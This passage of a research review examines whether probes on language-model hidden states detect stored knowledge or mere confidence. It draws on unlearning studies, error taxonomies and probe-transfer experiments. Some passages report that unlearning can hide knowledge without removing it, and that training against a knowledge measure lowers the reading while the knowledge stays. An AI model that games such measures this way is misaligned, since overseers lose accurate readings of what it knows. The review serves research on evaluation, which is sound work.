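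If a question that a model has unlearned looks internally like one it never knew, these probes should be good at detecting the original model's real gaps in knowledge. But the pre-generation probes ranked questions no better than probes fitted to the original models. In six comparisons, AUROC rose three times and fell three times, with every value between 0.46 and 0.64.

The Brier score, which also depends on how high the predicted probabilities are, improved in four of the six comparisons. But a probe trained mostly on correct answers will give high scores to nearly everything, and adding failures to its training data brings the scores down. On one hard test, where Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.7% of questions correctly, the Brier score improved from 0.719 to 0.490, still worse than the 0.186 from predicting 24.7% for every question. Adding random noise to the model during probe training, without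 unlearning, improved the Brier score more than unlearning did in five of the six comparisons. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on removing particular knowledge.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) examined how unlearning affects the "known" and "unknown" features that Ferrando and colleagues had discovered. The researchers used gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B until the model correctly answered none of the test questions about a chosen person, or training reached 200 epochs. Across 20 people, the "known" features became active somewhat less often, but the "unknown" features did not become more active. The hidden state at the person's name still pointed to about as many related words as before.

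If a correctness probe relied on these features, its score would probably fall after unlearning, but not to the level it gives an unfamiliar name. This evidence is indirect because the features indicate only whether the model recognises a name.

### How to test a correctness probe directly

A direct test could use the protocol for added knowledge, replacing teaching with unlearning, but it would also need Kaleem's reference models. Researchers would compare the probe's scores on the same questions in four models: one that knows the facts, one that has gone through ordinary unlearning, one with the facts suppressed above frozen layers, and a reference model that was never taught them. Retraining a large model without a few facts is too expensive, so researchers would have to invent facts and add them by fine-tuning, though models may store these differently from facts learned in their original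 training.

Kaleem's invented people would each need more than one fact. With only one, the never-taught reference model's training would not include the forgotten people's names, so a probe that detects only familiar names would still give the expected low scores. If each person had a birth city, a profession and a first book, the reference model could learn everything except the city.

After successful unlearning, nearly every answer to a forgotten question is wrong. The usual AUROC needs both right and wrong answers, so it would be useless on those questions. Researchers could instead put each model's average score s on a scale like Kaleem's:

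position = (s_unlearned − s_never-taught) / (s_original − s_never-taught)

Suppose the probe's average score is 0.80 on the original model, 0.30 on the reference and 0.70 on the unlearned model. The position is (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 0.8, so unlearning has moved the score only a fifth of the way to the reference. If the reference scored 0.75 instead, the score would mostly reflect the question, and the gap between the original and the reference would be too small for the position to be useful. The denominator measures how much the score depends on having learned the fact, with the question held fixed, so researchers could test the knowledge hypothesis with the original model and the reference alone.

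The position can also be negative. Unlearned models often assign the right answer a lower probability than an ignorant model would, so a probe might score them below the reference. The probe would then be detecting traces of the unlearning itself.

#### Frozen and refitted probes

The test needs two versions of the probe. A frozen probe, fitted to the original model, shows what would happen if a developer kept using the same probe after unlearning. But its score could change just because the hidden states drift, especially with RMU, which is designed to shift them.

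A refitted probe learns from the hidden states and grades of the model under test. Researchers shouldn't train it on the forgotten questions, because nearly all would be labelled "wrong", and the probe could learn to recognise them as a group. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) used athletes the model was meant to remember to train probes that predict which of three sports an athlete plays, then applied the probes to athletes the model was meant to forget. After some versions of the unlearning, early layers still represented the forgotten sports almost perfectly. A refitted correctness probe could likewise learn from questions about retained facts and questions the model could never answer, then score the forgotten questions.

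If the frozen probe's score stays high but the refitted probe's score falls to the reference model's level, the frozen probe has become outdated. If both scores stay high in the suppressed model but are low in the reference model, the probes are detecting the stored fact.

High accuracy from a refitted probe can also mislead. Rupa and Andy found that a probe for memorised text still scored a perfect 1.000 after five published unlearning methods were tested on a small model. They warn against using raw probe accuracy to judge whether text has been removed, because a probe can tell passages apart from their tokens alone.

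#### Neighbouring facts as controls

The controls should be close to the forgotten fact. For a forgotten birth city, they could include the same person's profession and other people's birth cities. If the score falls as much for these controls as for the forgotten fact, the probe is responding to the person, the type of question or general damage to the model.

Researchers would have to grade the model's answers to these controls again after unlearning, because it may have lost that knowledge too. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) wrote harmless questions using keywords from the material that models were meant to forget. Unlearned models gave extremely poor or garbled responses to as many as 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them and standard benchmarks had shown little damage.

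Some neighbouring facts are poor controls because they let the model infer the forgotten one. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also titled *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it still knows that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can work out the answer, so a probe might be right to give the question a high score. This problem is easier to avoid with invented facts, because researchers can choose ones that don't imply each other.

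#### Checking the unlearned model

A model's own statements don't reliably show whether it has lost a fact. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a model declined 1.85% of questions about hazardous biology before unlearning with RMU and 1.36% afterward. Models trained with gradient ascent often chose "I don't know" when it was the last option in a multiple-choice question, but they chose the last option about as often when the researchers replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence. When the researchers varied the position, the models chose either option at about the rate expected by chance. Grading should therefore separate wrong answers, refusals and garbled text, since a probe's scores might differ between them.

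Unlearning may also replace a fact with a false one, and a probe that detects whether the model has any stored answer would still give the question a high score. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes detecting this by asking the model yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer is right. The proposed answers include the true one, false ones that appeared in the unlearning data, and false ones that didn't. If the fact was really removed, the model should be unsure about all of them. A model that confidently accepts a false answer from the unlearning data has probably learned it as a substitute.

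Finally, the unlearning method must not use the probe that researchers are testing. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduces a measure of how accessible knowledge remains after unlearning, and reports that training a model to lower this measure does so without really deleting the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method trains against decoders at several layers, so low readings from similar decoders would be weak evidence of removal. They also tested relearning. The model's score for knowledge of the news articles fell from 63.7 to 40.1 after unlearning, then rose to 45.3 when they fine-tuned it on a small part of the forgotten material. Some of the knowledge came back, though the score stayed below the 50.1 reached with the best-known relearning-resistant method they tested.

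## Whether the model-specific signal is knowledge or confidence

A third view is that probes detect something specific to the target model, but that this is the strength of the model's recall, or its confidence, not whether its answer is right. A probe would then give a high score to a question about a person's birthplace if the model firmly associates that person with the wrong city.

The small self-probe advantage on factual disagreement questions fits the confidence hypothesis as well as the knowledge hypothesis. Two models that have stored different information will be confident about different questions, and each will usually be right where it is confident. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need questions that a model answers confidently but incorrectly.

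### Errors that come from stored associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors that draw on stored associations from errors that don't. A model that has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess "Portland" when completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". It may complete the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text. This answer is also wrong, since Obama was born in Honolulu, but it draws on something the model learned about him.

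They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

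At layer 25 of LLaMA, the hidden states for unassociated errors formed their own cluster, but those for associated errors overlapped heavily with those for correct answers. When each group was compared with correct answers, the silhouette coefficient was 0.40 for unassociated errors and 0.00 for associated errors, where values near 0 mean the groups overlap and 1 means they are fully separate. Some similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. But they also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token directly, and this affected both groups in much the same way.

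They then trained probes to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA and includes, for comparison, two measures that don't use hidden states.

| Predictor | Correct answers against unassociated errors | Correct answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
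| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The good results on unassociated errors are weak evidence for either the knowledge or the confidence view, because page views predicted these errors nearly as well. LLaMA mostly made them about obscure people, so a probe could detect them from question-side information alone.

Associated errors are more informative. Page views predicted these errors no better than chance, so a person's fame didn't help, and the probes lost more than half of their above-chance performance, as expected if they mainly detect recall. The remaining signal, 0.65 to 0.69, could reflect some information about correctness, but there are simpler explanations. By definition, the model relied on the name more in every associated error than it did in the average correct answer, so a probe could learn to treat very strong reliance as a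 sign of error. A probe could also learn which of the four kinds of question produced more associated errors.

Training a model to refuse had similar limits. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors but 28% of those with associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

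### When correctness and the model's own verdict conflict

A model can also reject its own correct answer or endorse a wrong one. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used such cases to test whether a direction trained on correctness tracks whether the answer is correct or whether the model judges it correct.

Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film character, with eight attempts at each question. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept the pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

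Lu then subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. Each question contributed one answer of each kind, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the direction. Lu tested the maths direction on the film questions and the film direction on the maths questions, using only answers that the model had misjudged. In all eight tests, a wrong answer that the model endorsed was more likely than not to score above a right answer that it rejected, with probabilities from 0.57 to 0.87.

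A simplified version of Lu's mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden state is

h = o·u + s·v

where o is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is 1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. The vectors u and v are the parts of the hidden state that go with correctness and with the verdict. Right answers that the model endorses average u + v, and wrong answers that it rejects average −u − v. The difference between these averages is the direction 2(u + v). Along it, an endorsed wrong answer outscores a rejected right answer by

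2(v − u) · 2(u + v) = 4(|v|² − |u|²).

The direction therefore follows the verdict whenever v is longer than u, even though it also contains u.

A direction can score below chance and still carry information about correctness. When the model's verdict is always wrong, any score that follows the verdict ranks the answers backwards, much as signs of the source model's success mislead a cross-model probe on disagreement questions. Lu also ran a regression on all the answers, including those where the verdict was right, and compared only answers to the same question. The regression used a direction built from right and wrong answers that had received the same verdict. After transfer to the other subject, the direction's score was related to correctness in all eight tests (coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23), but more strongly to the verdict (0.35 to 0.69).

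Lu's result applies to pre-generation probes only by analogy, because Lu read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, when the model may already have formed a verdict on what it wrote. A pre-generation probe reads the state before there is an answer, so it can't distinguish right and wrong answers to the same question. Lu's sample is also unusual because it includes only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and on which it gives clear verdicts.

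The analogy is probably closer for facts than for maths. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the confidence models state after answering predicts correctness modestly better than the confidence they state before, with a smaller gain on factual recall. Much of a model's confidence about a fact may therefore be present before it answers, although the confidence a model states can differ from what a probe can read.

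### Sorting errors by repeated sampling

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers. They gave three models 4,000 questions from PopQA and allowed them to reply "I don't know". For each question, the model gave one greedy answer and five random samples. If the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sample was correct, the researchers counted the right answer as reachable. If no sample was correct, they called the error uncertain when at most two samples repeated it and confident when at least four did.

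| Model | Errors with a reachable answer | Uncertain errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71 | 180 | 259 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33 | 123 | 83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 35 | 328 | 576 |

The first group is small partly because there are only five samples per question. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt, all five samples will be wrong 77% of the time. The label also doesn't establish that a model knows the answer, since it can reach a right answer by luck.

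Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe to separate questions with at least one correct answer among the six from questions with none. It had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95, but the models had declined to answer most of the questions in the second group, so the probe may largely have been predicting refusals.

The probe's performance on the model's errors is more useful here. The researchers flagged a question if its probe score was closer to "no correct answer" than the scores of about 90% of the questions the model had answered correctly. Uncertain errors were flagged 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones. Confident errors therefore scored more like correct answers, as the confidence view predicts. The probe also separated the two kinds of error no better than the entropy of the model's first answer token, a simple measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible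 tokens.

One result favours the knowledge view. Among wrong answers from LLaMA and Gemma, the probe was better than entropy at identifying errors for which a right answer was reachable. The hidden state may therefore contain some information about the available answers beyond the uncertainty of the first token. The size of this effect is very uncertain, though, because there were only 71 and 35 such errors.

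The researchers also moved the hidden state along a direction associated with having no correct answer. This increased refusals by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points on confident ones. Random directions with the same effect on unrelated text increased refusals on uncertain errors by 1 to 9 points.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred each model's probe to the other models. For each pair of models, they used neutral Wikipedia sentences to fit a linear map from the second model's hidden states to the first's, then applied the first model's probe to the mapped states. The transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. They also flagged uncertain errors 15 to 32 points more often than confident ones, so the weakness on confident errors carried over.

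Unlike the cross-model probes in the swap experiments, these transferred probes read the target's own hidden states. The result suggests that different models represent the signal similarly. It doesn't show that the signal has the same value in each model, so it leaves open whether the signal is shared difficulty, stored knowledge or confidence.

### Why confidence may be enough

Someone who wants to predict a model's errors could argue that the distinction matters little in practice. A probe that tracks confidence can still predict errors if confidence and correctness usually coincide, as they do for many questions.

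LLaMA's results in the study by Cheang and colleagues show how far this could go. Suppose a probe gave a score of 1 to every correct answer and every associated error, and 0 to every unassociated error. It would detect recall perfectly and have no information about whether the recalled answer was right. Unassociated errors made up 84% of all errors, and the probe would rank correct answers above them. It would tie on the other 16%, so its AUROC would be

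0.84 + 0.16/2 = 0.92.

Such a probe could still be sensitive to what a particular model has learned. If fine-tuning taught the model a new fact, its recall of that fact would strengthen and the probe's score would rise. A system that looks up an answer whenever recall is weak would also avoid many errors.

The reply is less convincing for well-known subjects. About 29% of LLaMA's errors were associated for the people with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with only about 1% for those with the fewest. A probe that detects recall would therefore miss a larger share of errors on topics people are more likely to ask about.

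Larger models may have the same problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors that a model repeated in all 15 random samples as well as in its greedy answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, these consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly in number as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, while inconsistent errors fell sharply. If that pattern continues, confidence will become a poorer guide to the errors that remain.

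### Testing confidently and consistently wrong answers

Consistent errors are a natural test because the confidence view predicts that probes will score them highly. Tan and colleagues trained one set of probes to separate correct answers from consistent errors and another to separate correct answers from inconsistent errors. Across four models and two datasets, the probes' AUROC was 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 for consistent ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, fell to between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors.

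The probes therefore used more than the variation between samples. But they read the finished answer, and the correct answers in the comparison didn't have to be consistent. A probe could learn that unusually consistent answers were more often wrong in this selected set, or that some topics produced more errors.

Adding a probe on the hidden states of a second model that had processed the same question and answer raised the AUROC on consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08. The second model could help because it often didn't share the error. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

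No published study appears to have run the corresponding test, with confidence held fixed, on a pre-generation probe. Researchers would sample many answers to each question and keep only the questions that the model answered the same way every time. They would then match right and wrong answers on the probability the model gave each answer, and score an ordinary probe on the matched questions. If the probe detects only confidence, its AUROC should be close to 0.5.

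A higher score still wouldn't establish knowledge, because the questions the model consistently gets wrong might be harder. To control for this, researchers could choose questions that one model consistently gets right and another consistently gets wrong, with similar confidence. If each model's self-probe gave higher scores to the questions that model got right, neither confidence nor shared difficulty could easily explain the result. Fine-tuning models on false facts would provide more of these questions, and researchers would know where the errors came from.

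The test would need many more confident errors than the current studies have. Qwen3.5-9B has 83, and comparing them with 83 matched correct answers would give an AUROC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.045. A standard error of 0.01 would be small enough to detect an effect the size of the self-probe advantage on factual questions, but it would require roughly 1,700 confident errors and as many matched correct answers.
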